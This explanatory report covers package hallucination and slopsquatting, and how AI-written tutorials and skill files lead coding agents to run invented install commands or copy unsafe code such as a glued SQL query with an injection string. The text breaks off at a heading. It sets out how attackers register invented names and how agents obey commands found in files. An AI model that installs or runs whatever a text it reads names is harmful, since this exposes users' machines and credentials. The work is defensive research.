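# How AI-written code snippets and tutorials pass insecure or invented practices to coding agents

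## What do coding agents read, and how does a practice differ from a false fact?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files and web pages, writes code and runs commands until it finishes a programming task. Other language models now write much of the text it reads, including tutorials, documentation and instruction files. Some of that text names software that does not exist or shows an unsafe way of doing a job. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes a case from January 2026 in which 237 GitHub repositories contained an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that nobody had published and whose name a model had made up. Eriksen then published an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded a few times a day. He attributes the downloads to agents carrying out the instruction, though download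 counts alone don't identify who or what made the requests.

An instruction like this contains both a false statement, that the package exists, and a practice, fetching the package and running it. The two need different remedies because correcting the page fixes the false statement, but the practice can reappear long afterward in code that the page gave no example of.

### How much code agents write

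Coding agents became common within about a year, but survey estimates of how common differ widely. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports much lower use among the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered in late April, with 37% using agents daily and another 13% weekly. The mix of jobs explains little of the gap, since only 40% of the full-stack developers in the Stack Overflow sample reported daily use. The surveys also differ in dates, question wording and recruitment, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. Use is clearly rising, though. Stack Overflow found that 31% used agents at any frequency in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026.

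Estimates of the share of code written by AI vary just as widely. In the survey behind JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. They put code written with some AI help at 38% and code written by hand at 27%. These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and the analysts used midpoints; scaled to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports a lower share for the first quarter of 2026, about 30% of merged code (code that a team has accepted into its shared code base). This figure also comes from developers' own estimates, at more than 500 organisations.

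Companies that build the models report higher shares. Pichai (2026) says in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of new code at Google is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. That wording does not limit the figure to agents, although others have since quoted it as if it did. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the share was roughly 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% if one includes scripts that are run once and thrown away.

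None of these percentages deserves much weight by itself, but even the lowest means that an agent opening a code base today will often read what another model wrote.

### One task, from request to finished code

Suppose a developer at a small shop asks an agent to add a page where staff can look up a customer by surname and see a thumbnail of the customer's photograph. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides such work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the phases blending together.

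"Context" is the text a model is given to produce its next output. At the start, it contains the developer's request, the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the tools the model may use and, in many projects, a file of the project's rules. It doesn't yet include the shop's code, so the agent searches the repository for anything about searching or customers. It opens orders.py, where an earlier developer built a page that looks up orders by number, then the file that sets up the database and the list of packages the project uses. Nothing in the repository handles images, so the agent searches the web and opens a tutorial on thumbnails.

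Each of these steps works the same way. The model outputs a structured request, such as one to read orders.py. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle as evaluating the prompt, calling tools, receiving results and repeating. The text grows quickly. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. All of the text must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including those it writes. By the time the agent starts on the customer page, the developer's two lines may be a tiny part of that text.

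The rest came from files and web pages, and nothing in the context reliably shows who wrote or checked them. The agent sees the thumbnail tutorial as plain text, perhaps with a web address. It can't tell from that whether a person ever ran the commands or a model generated the whole page in one go.

The agent then writes customers.py. It follows the layout of orders.py, including the way that file queries the database, and takes its image code from the tutorial. When it runs the program, Python stops with the error "No module named 'cv2'", which also enters the context. The agent runs a command to install the missing module, tries again, runs the project's tests and reports that the page is ready. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes an even smaller job, adding a like button, in which the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something it believes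 works. The developer then checks it by hand.

Most checks in this loop test whether the page works. If orders.py and customers.py both query the database unsafely, a test that looks up "Smith" will still pass. Commands get a little more scrutiny because many people make their agents ask first. 60% of Stack Overflow's respondents block system changes that they have not approved. But a person approving an installation sees a plausible package name, not the package's contents.

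### Why code in the context shapes new code

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the text so far. In its training text, later parts tend to resemble earlier parts, so a model that continues existing patterns predicts well. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, the model will supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context.

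In programming the tendency is mostly welcome. A developer wants the customer page to use the same names, error handling and helper functions as the order page. But a defect can be as regular as a convention. If five files build their database queries unsafely, the unsafe form looks like the project's convention when judged from the text alone.

The context is one of several influences on the code a model writes, since models have also learnt a lot about secure programming in training and can follow an instruction to apply it. Experiments confirm that nearby code affects security too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) cites earlier work in which secure or vulnerable example functions in the prompt changed the security of GitHub Copilot's completions, and it finds the same influence in agents that choose for themselves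 which files to open. The influence also occurs in retrieval-augmented code generation, where a search step adds examples or documentation to the context before the model starts writing.

### What an install command does

Most programs use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in a package registry. Python's main public registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Anyone can open an account and publish under any name that isn't taken, and nobody at the registry reads the code first.

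When someone types "pip install" followed by a name, pip looks up that name on PyPI and downloads a version of the package that suits the computer, along with any other packages it needs. Pip relies only on the name and does not check that the package does what the user wants or comes from the publisher they expect. If no package has that name, the command fails without doing harm, but if a stranger has registered the name, pip installs the stranger's package.

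Installing a package can run its author's code immediately. Some Python packages come as source code with a build script, which pip runs during installation. An npm package can declare scripts to run at install time, although some installation tools now block them by default. Even if nothing runs during installation, the package's code runs when a program imports it. This code normally has the permissions of the person or agent that started it, so it can read files, collect passwords and access keys, and send them elsewhere.

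The npx command, which comes with npm, downloads a package and runs it in one step. This leaves hardly any time to inspect the package first, as somebody could between installing a package with pip and using it. If the package is not already on the computer, npx asks for confirmation, but Eriksen observes that agents answer "y" as readily as most people do. Eriksen also notes that equivalent commands in other tools (bunx, pnpm dlx, yarn dlx) draw on the same registry.

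In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it, a mismatch the shop's agent has already encountered. Code that uses the OpenCV image library begins with "import cv2", but the package to install is opencv-python. Likewise, "import yaml" needs PyYAML, and "import bs4" needs beautifulsoup4. The import name refers to a module inside the package, while the package name is its label in the registry, and package authors choose the two separately. Python's error message gives only the import name, so the agent has to remember the package name, look it up or guess. It will almost certainly remember OpenCV's, because the pair appears in countless tutorials. For an obscure library, it may guess from the pattern of similar names and produce a plausible name that doesn't exist. Researchers who look up import names from model-written code in PyPI without first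 matching them to package names will also count correct code as invented.

Skill files bring such commands to agents directly. A skill file, usually named SKILL.md, is a text file that an agent loads when it needs instructions for a particular kind of task. It typically opens with a name and a short description, as in Anthropic's sample skill for verifying a change to a web page, and continues with instructions in ordinary language, which may include commands to run. Eriksen complains that people review these files as documentation, if they review them at all, while agents treat them as orders. A person reading a manual may notice that a command looks wrong, but an agent treats the same command in a skill file as the next step of its task.

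### A wrong date and an unsafe query

An agent might find two kinds of error in a tutorial. One is a false fact, a single wrong claim about the world. For example, the tutorial might say that Python 3.12 was released in 2022, when it was released in 2023. Somebody can correct that by changing one number. An agent may copy the wrong year into a comment or a help page, but it has no reason to get the release dates of other software wrong.

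In the other, the tutorial shows how to look up a customer by gluing the surname into a database query written in SQL, the standard language for such queries:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

For "Smith" this works. For "O'Brien" it fails, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early. And if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box, the condition becomes true for every row and the page returns every customer. The database receives one string and has no means of separating the programmer's part from the visitor's. The safe version sends them separately:

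```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The unsafe version demonstrates a practice, a way of doing a kind of task that an agent can repeat in new work. It contains no false sentence that an editor could delete. An agent can use the same gluing for orders, invoices or staff records, in a different file and even in a different programming language.

Security specialists classify such recurring errors using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software weakness. SQL injection, the attack that the glued query permits, is CWE-89. CWE-22 is path traversal, where a visitor manipulates a file name to reach files outside the intended folder, and CWE-522 covers poorly protected passwords and other credentials. A CWE number refers to a type of mistake, whereas a vulnerability is one exploitable instance in one program. Researchers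 can therefore use the list to study imitation. If an agent reads code with a CWE-89 weakness and then writes different code with the same weakness, a researcher can record the recurrence even though the two programs have almost no lines in common.

Three tests help decide whether an agent has picked up a practice or only a false fact. They are this report's own, not an established standard.

A text meets the action test when an agent does something because of it, such as changing a file or running a command. Repeating the text in an answer is not enough. Some false facts would also meet the test. For instance, a wrong end-of-support date for a library could lead an agent to keep an outdated version.

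The carry-over test is more demanding, and the wrong release year fails it. The pattern must appear in a task that the text did not cover, and must appear less often when the agent has not read the text. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the model would have written the unsafe query anyway, from habits it acquired in training. Carrying a pattern from a customer search to an invoice search is a short step, while going from careless queries to careless password storage would be a long one. Sun and colleagues find mainly short steps, within the same CWE class.

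A pattern meets the knowledge test when the agent follows it even though the same model can identify what is wrong with it when asked. This separates copying from ignorance. A model that does not know about SQL injection needs better training, while one that knows and copies the pattern anyway might be helped by a review step or cleaner examples to read. However, a question such as "does this contain any bugs?" prompts the model to look for them, so a correct answer shows that the model had the knowledge but does not show whether it used that knowledge while writing.

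The glued query can pass all three tests. An invented package name is harder to classify. It passes the action test as soon as an agent tries to install it, and a model asked to check the registry might well answer that no such package exists. But the name is tied to one job, and correcting it in one file fixes that file, just as correcting a wrong date would. The habit of installing whatever package the text names without first looking it up, however, could carry over to other jobs.

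## How often do models invent package names, and why?

Researchers call an error like react-codeshift a package hallucination, meaning that a model refers to a package that does not exist in the registry at the time. The most thorough recent count, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), found that five widely used models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned. Small models that people run on their own computers invent names much more often. How often a particular name recurs matters as much as the overall rate, because registering a name in advance is only useful if a model will produce it again.

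### How a name counts as invented

A researcher has to extract the package names from a model's reply and then look each one up in the registry. Both steps are more error-prone than they seem.

The word after "pip install" is a package name, but models seldom write install commands unprompted. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the study most later work builds on, found them in only 7% of outputs. Import statements are far more common, but the name they contain may differ from the package's, as with cv2. Instead of using imports, the researchers asked the same model which packages the code needed and, separately, which would help with the original task. They compared the answers with lists of all PyPI and npm names from 10 January 2024. For GPT-4 Turbo's Python results, about 98% of the names they counted came from these two questions and only 2%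 from install commands.

Churilov takes package names from the install commands and imports in the code itself. Some imports use a different name from the package they belong to, so Churilov looks for these in a published table of about 1,157 common import names and drops them unless the model also gave the name as something to install. Churilov checks the remaining names against the live registries, and counts a name as absent only if two separate interfaces to the registry both report it missing, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compares each existing package's creation date with the time of the reply, because a package published later does not make the model's answer correct.

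Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used package lists from 2025 and did not filter out import names. In those versions, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the five models, had 1,394 mentions counted as invented. Of these, 189 were correct imports, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were strings that no registry would accept, and 12 were dropped for other reasons, leaving 1,098. The rates for all five models fell by about a fifth in version 4 (November 2026), but the older, higher figures still circulate.

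Other counting errors can be larger, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows how names were counted. Modules such as os and math come with Python and appear in no registry, so a simple lookup flags them as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on eight small models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. With default settings, the average Python rate was 32.3% with this error and 24.7% without it, and in one other configuration the gap reached 9.4 percentage points. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first searched whole replies for package names, which picked up abbreviations such as "np" and ordinary English words. Their tool gave up on 79% of prompts because of supposedly invented names. That fell to 57% when they searched only the code, and to 30% when they also matched import names to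 package names. The fixes may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt sets overlapped but were not identical, and they also updated a software library along the way.

A simple lookup can undercount invented names too, because it treats an invented name as real if somebody has already registered it. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Importing Phantoms* by also counting a package as invented if it was first released after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learnt of it.

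### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript as well. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The other half were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples led to 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct invented names.

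The commercial models invented package names at an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models, whose weights anyone can download. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, so the comparison is between one company's models and the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.1% and 35.7%.

### Rates in 2026

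Churilov put the same prompts, once each, to five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 replies.

| Model | Invented mentions | Share of mentions | Share of replies | Python, share of mentions | JavaScript, share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
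| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The two overall rates use different denominators. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 39,969 replies containing 1,098 invented package mentions. The rate per mention, 3.63%, is the share of all package mentions that were invented, which implies a total of roughly 30,200 mentions. The rate per generation, 2.34%, is the share of replies with at least one invented name, or about 935 replies. Those replies contained 1.2 invented mentions on average. A developer deciding whether to trust a package name from Haiku can use the rate per mention, about 1 in 28, and one estimating how often a request will produce any invented name can use the rate per generation, about 1 in 43.

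The 1,098 mentions covered 605 distinct names, an average of 1.8 mentions per name. Catching all of these mistakes would require registering up to 605 names, but registering far fewer would catch a large share of them.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention and the lowest per generation. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its figures may not reflect normal use.

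DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now invents package names at a rate within the range of the commercial models, whose rates have hardly improved on the best results of 2024. But the results from the two years are less comparable than the similar percentages suggest, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly counted packages that models listed when asked, while Churilov counted names in the code. A model that writes code using three familiar libraries may, when asked what else would be useful, suggest a fourth that may not exist.

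Small models still invent package names more often than large ones. Djire and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on package recommendations in four languages. Mistral 7B invented 16.1% of the names and Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented 47.9%. These models are older, but people still run them where computing power is scarce or code must stay on site.

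### Model size and programming language

Larger models generally invent fewer names. Krishna and colleagues gave 11 models 91 prompts in each of three languages, repeated this five times, and recorded the share of replies with at least one invented package. That share had a correlation of about −0.54 with model size, or −0.59 with size on a logarithmic scale. Their p-value for the first figure, 0.001, fits a sample of 33, which would mean that they treated each model's three languages as independent observations. With only 11 models, the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Llama 3.1 was an exception to the pattern, as the 8B model averaged 15.2% and the 70-billion-parameter version 22.8%. Scores on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability, correlated more strongly with the rates than size did, at −0.79.

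Djire and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested two model sizes within each family. The rate fell with the larger model, from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek-Coder, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Gemma and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen. The pattern is less reliable among more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models in Churilov's test, does slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both rates, and Churilov has no explanation.

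*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found no effect of model size in Rust, whose packages are called crates. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate of invention was about 20% with both half a billion and 32 billion parameters. The paper's list of the most frequent inventions casts doubt on this result, because it contains parts of Rust's standard library and several ordinary type names with a stray "t" in front, which looks like a leftover from a tab character in the extraction. If such errors make up much of the count, they could easily hide a difference between models.

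Studies disagree about which languages have higher rates of invented package names. Krishna and colleagues report average rates of 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust. They suggest that JavaScript's rate is lower because npm has 3.4 million names already taken, so a made-up name is more likely to match a real package. Churilov also finds a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript in every model, but Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, with averages of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

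Churilov attributes the reversal to the models, which may have learnt npm's naming style more thoroughly than Python's. The counting method might also explain part of it. The two studies that counted packages from import statements found higher rates of invented names in Python, where import names and package names differ most often. Churilov's table covers only the common mismatches, so rarer ones still count as inventions. When Djire and colleagues asked models directly for package names, four models had a higher rate of invented names for JavaScript, three had a higher rate for Python, and one had the same rate for both. Settling the question would require counting the same set of replies both ways.

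### Stable habits or random slips

In Python tests with four models, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, with only 18% in between. Some invented names are evidently one-off errors, while others are close to the model's standard answer to that prompt.

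The 43% applies to names that a model had already produced once, and such a sample favours names that it produces often. This makes the sample useful for judging the risk from attackers, but it doesn't mean that 43% of all prompts lead a model to invent the same name repeatedly. Some of the repetition may also come from the set-up. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and in the main experiment the models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, which removes nearly all randomness. If the rerun kept that setting, the same question would tend to get the same answer.

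Other results also suggest, though, that random token choice doesn't cause most inventions. When Djire and colleagues made models always take the most probable token, the average rate fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%. Spracklen and colleagues discarded improbable tokens in several ways and saw no improvement. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) charts one model's token probabilities for a prompt about web frameworks. Two invented names start out as likely answers, while two valid alternatives start near zero. This is a single, chosen example, but it shows what the probabilities look like for a stable invention. Chance does add errors at high temperatures. GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at its maximum temperature, compared with about 6% in the main experiment.

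A few invented names also recur across models, while many come from only one. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models. In 2026, Churilov found 104 names that all five models in the study had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. The other names average fewer than two mentions each across all five models. Counting distinct names therefore makes invention look more random than counting mentions does.

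Any two of the five models share fewer invented names than this might suggest. On average across the ten pairs, only 22% of the names invented by at least one model in a pair are invented by both. The overlap is highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which share 344 of 1,005 names. It is only 18% for the two Anthropic models, so models from the same developer don't necessarily make the same mistakes. However, Raj and Sahu found that switching to a larger model from the same family rarely helped. When Llama 3.1 8B failed on a prompt twice, they passed the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The larger model may not have invented the same name, and about a third of their prompts were designed to provoke the error.

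When a model repeatedly invents the same package name, it may be treating the package as real. Spracklen and colleagues checked this by asking four models whether real and invented names were valid Python packages. Three of the models correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own output, while CodeLlama labeled most names valid. Models can therefore often identify an invented name as invalid when asked, though the question itself raises doubt about the name.

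### What might cause the inventions

Researchers have proposed several causes, and it is useful to separate what they counted from how they interpret the counts.

The first explanation is that models blend two real names. The invented react-codeshift looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, both real tools for rewriting code. Researchers usually measure similarity by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The invented name is six edits from jscodeshift and five from react-codemod, so a search for one- or two-character slips would miss the connection.

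Spracklen and colleagues counted the edits separating each invented Python name from the nearest real one. The distance was one or two edits for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9% and six or more for 48.6%. This rules out simple misspelling as the main cause. It is consistent with models blending real names, but a name made up from nothing would also be far from every real name. A proper test would split invented names into parts, check whether the parts come from packages that suit the task, and compare the result with what chance would produce. None of the studies here did that, so blending remains a conjecture supported by suggestive examples.

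Churilov's shared names are closer to real ones, with 54 of the 104 only one edit away from a registered package. But the two registries now hold about five million names, so a short name will often be one edit away from a registered one by chance. Churilov notes that allowing two edits would match 81 of the 104, but we would learn very little from those matches.

The evidence for overextended naming conventions is better, at least as a description of the errors. npm lets organisations group packages under a prefix, or scope, such as @opentelemetry, which holds 170 packages for monitoring software. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 imports the real @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node and, in the line above, @opentelemetry/auto, which follows the same pattern but does not exist. Ember, a framework for web applications, offers modules such as @ember/service that programmers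 import under that name but can't install separately, because they come inside Ember's main package. Four of the 104 shared names are of this kind.

Models also invent package names in other languages. Go packages are usually named by a web address, often on github.com. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that small code models mostly produced addresses of the right form, but more than half of their github.com addresses led to no repository. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues found that 33% of the invented names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had. About 45% of the supposed inventions in their full count were parts of Rust's standard library that the model's code treated as external packages. Those errors can be fixed in the code without installing anything.

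Some invented names may come from the conventions of another language. Of the invented Python names in the 2024 study, 8.7% were valid npm packages, and all the other registries together accounted for 0.8%. Models may be confusing Python with JavaScript, but npm was also by far the largest registry, with 5.1 million packages at the time, so it would produce the most accidental matches even without such confusion. Spracklen and colleagues don't estimate how many matches to expect by chance.

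Churilov suggests a third cause, which would explain why models from different companies invent the same names. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and the companies train their models on much the same public text. This is the most interesting proposal about how errors spread, since it would trace a model's false install command to human shorthand. It is untested, and testing it would require searching a training corpus for the 104 shared names to see whether they appear there as nicknames more often than names that only one model invents. The idea doesn't fit especially well with the low overlap between the two Anthropic models, or with the evidence from 2024, when most names were unique to one model even though several of the models were close relatives.

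The prompts may contribute too. All five models answered the same questions, and some of the synthetic ones mention a library, as in a request for code that "imports the PyGlove library". If such a prompt refers to a library loosely, all five models could follow it to the same wrong package name. Every model invented names more often on synthetic prompts, at roughly 5% of mentions, than on Stack Overflow questions, at 2% to 3%. Churilov thinks this is because synthetic prompts differ more from what the models saw in training.

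Models probably also invent package names partly because their training data contains little text about some subjects. Spracklen and colleagues found higher rates for questions and packages that had become popular in the preceding year, and took this as a sign that the models' training data ended too early. But the models Churilov tested, which are two years newer, still do worse on the same "recent" prompts from 2023. Their training data should cover that year, so the cut-off date can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps people have written less about those packages. The same pattern appears with functions. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested models on cloud services and found that, for rarely used functions, more than half of the failures were calls to functions that did not exist.

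Missing knowledge can't fully explain invented package names, because models mix real and invented names in one answer. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a reply by Llama 3.1 8B to a request about weather-forecasting software that named two real packages and two invented ones. According to the paper, the model doesn't reliably separate valid names from merely plausible ones, and where it draws the line changes with the task. This agrees with the finding that models can often recognise their own inventions, but it describes the failure more than it explains the cause.

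Spracklen and colleagues ruled out one suspected cause, that models reproduce the names of packages since deleted from the registry. Of 12,871 Python packages deleted since 2020, only 133 appeared among the invented names, making up 0.17% of those names.

### When the prompt supplies the name, and what agents might do differently

All these rates apply to names that the model produced without prompting. Krishna and colleagues call this natural hallucination, as opposed to induced hallucination, where the request already names a package that does not exist. Induced hallucination was nearly twice as frequent in their tests, although they made far fewer attempts at it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models complied when a user with a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent npm package. One of them supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. The model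 with the lowest overall rate in that study responded to a similar request by describing a nonexistent package as Microsoft's, which gives the reader another reason not to check whether it exists. When Djire and colleagues put made-up names into their prompts, rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and 81% to 95% of the Ruby packages were invented.

This kind may well be more important for coding agents, because a tutorial or skill file that names a non-existent package puts the same sort of false premise into the context. The model can then repeat the name simply by accepting what it reads, even if it would not have invented the name itself.

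The main studies here evaluated single replies from models that could neither search the registry nor see a failed installation. Agents can do both, so an agent might drop a wrong name at the first error message or try a second invented name that happens to exist. The measured rates therefore can't be converted into a rate of bad installations per task.

Churilov reused the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues published in January 2025. Newer models may have been trained on them, which would make Churilov's rates too low. Churilov added no new prompts, to keep the comparison with 2024 exact.

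## How are invented names exploited, and how often has it happened?

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models invent, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the registrant's code. Researchers have published harmless packages under invented names and seen them downloaded. There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same. In the only study to check, one of 2,282 invented names had been registered with malware. The largest campaign labelled "AI slopsquatting" probably did not involve names that models invent.

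### From a repeated name to running code

Suppose a model usually recommends the same non-existent package when asked a certain kind of question. An attacker who notices this publishes a malicious package under that name. A developer at another company then asks a similar question and gets the same name, and the developer or an agent installs the package. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's computer. The attacker never contacts the victim and needs only the access to the model that any customer has.

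Finding and registering invented names costs very little. Registration is free, and the 199,840 replies in Churilov's study cost about $1,160 in model fees. One registration can also reach customers of several AI companies if their models invent the same name. But some names can't be registered. After Churilov sent out an early list of names that several models had invented, PyPI's security staff reported that their existing rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names open to registration. Socket, a security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

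Once someone registers an invented package name, checking the registry no longer shows that the name was invented, because the package now exists. The error message that might have stopped an agent from installing it also disappears. The only thing left to correct is then the practice of installing whatever package a text names.

Two older attacks also use misleading package names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes packages in the public registry under the same names as a company's private packages, and a badly configured build tool fetches the public version. The security researcher Alex Birsan described this attack in 2021, and Microsoft (2026) reported a case in May 2026 in which malicious npm packages used prefixes that copied real organisations'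 internal ones.

In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from a model. This can overlap with typosquatting, since an invented name may be one character away from a real one, but the two call for different defenses. A spelling filter can catch many typosquats but will miss most invented names. A company can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its tools never to look for private names in a public registry, but that doesn't protect a developer who asks for a public package that a model made up.

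The word "slopsquatting" combines "typosquatting" with "slop", slang for careless AI output. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined it in 2025.

### The huggingface-cli test

In the best-known demonstration, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 programming questions covering five languages and platforms to several models and noted which invented packages came up more than once. One was huggingface-cli. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did have a command-line program with that name, but it came as an optional part of a Python package with a different name. In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless, empty package as huggingface-cli. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in the next three months.

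Lanyado also found the mistaken install command in a README, the introductory page of a code repository, that belonged to a research project at Alibaba. People who read the README can copy the mistake without asking a model anything, and so can an agent that opens the page. The command may have come from a model, but a person who knows the program's name could easily make the same mistake unaided.

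The 30,000 downloads, over 300 a day, show that the name was in demand and that an attacker who owned it could have delivered a lot of malicious code. They don't show how many people were involved, because security scanners and mirror sites fetch new packages automatically, and a company's build system may download the same package every time it runs. Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package under a nonsense name to estimate what share of the downloads came from scanners. But this comparison can't separate developers who followed a model from those who followed the README or guessed the package's name from the program's name.

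The test also used a name that was unusually likely to attract downloads, because huggingface-cli refers to a tool that a great many people wanted. Eriksen's react-codeshift drew a few downloads a day, and most invented names would probably draw closer to that number, or fewer.

### How many invented names somebody has registered

A success with one well-chosen name is weak evidence of how often outsiders register invented names on their own initiative. In November 2026, Churilov checked the 2,282 names that five models had invented in April. Somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%) within about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

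One of the 25 carried malware, and npm had already removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from one to 23. Some of the 22 may well be innocent, since a programmer naming a new package can choose the same plausible name that a model invented. The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model produced, so we can't tell whether being invented by a model makes a name any more likely to be registered.

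Even in the one malicious case, it is unclear whether the attacker chose the name because AI models had invented it. Attackers publish packages by the hundred, so one could match an invented name by chance.

Churilov also accidentally tested whether publishing a list of invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, PyPI's security staff and Socket privately received the names that all five models had in common. The next day, the same list was mistakenly published in the study's public code repository and an open archive. Churilov noticed in July, but the list remained available in the repository's history and the archive until 7 November, and someone else's public copy still contains it.

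The leak had no visible effect on how often outsiders registered the names. The main comparison was between the leaked names and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Among names of similar frequency and length, outsiders had registered none of 87 leaked names and two of 101 unpublished ones. In the full sets, they had registered one of 104 leaked names and 24 of 2,178 others, about 1% in each case.

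That result is weaker than it sounds because the study was small. At a rate of 1%, about one of the 104 leaked names would have been registered anyway. If the leak had doubled the rate, we would expect two, a difference too small to detect reliably. By Churilov's calculation, a study of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%, or roughly 11 registered names instead of one.

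Churilov's 95% confidence interval for the main comparison excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but the numbers are so small that this limit changes easily. It depends partly on the two registrations among the 101 unpublished names, and it rose to 4.2 points when Churilov compared the leaked names with all the others. Both intervals are compatible with a leak tripling the rate, from about 1% to 3%.

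Attackers may also never have seen the list. The archive recorded 20 downloads, and there is one known outside copy of the repository. The 13 names printed in versions of the paper may have had more readers. Somebody registered one of those 13 but none of the 91 names that appeared only in the leaked list, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). The registered package was one of the two empty ones. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about an obscure leak, but very little about what would happen if somebody posted such a list on a criminal forum.

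Churilov also found that at least 23 package names the models suggested had hosted malicious packages in the past, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, all since removed. Churilov calls these names natural targets because the models still suggest them. npm has put placeholders under its 13 names, which keeps outsiders from registering them again.

The malicious packages may have come first, in which case attackers did not choose those names because models invent them. A package that was online for a few weeks may leave its name in other people's code and in security reports, and a model trained on those pages may then repeat it. Deleted packages explained very few of the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues collected in 2024, so this group is probably small, but it matters because somebody has already used these names for harm.

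### Repositories and skills

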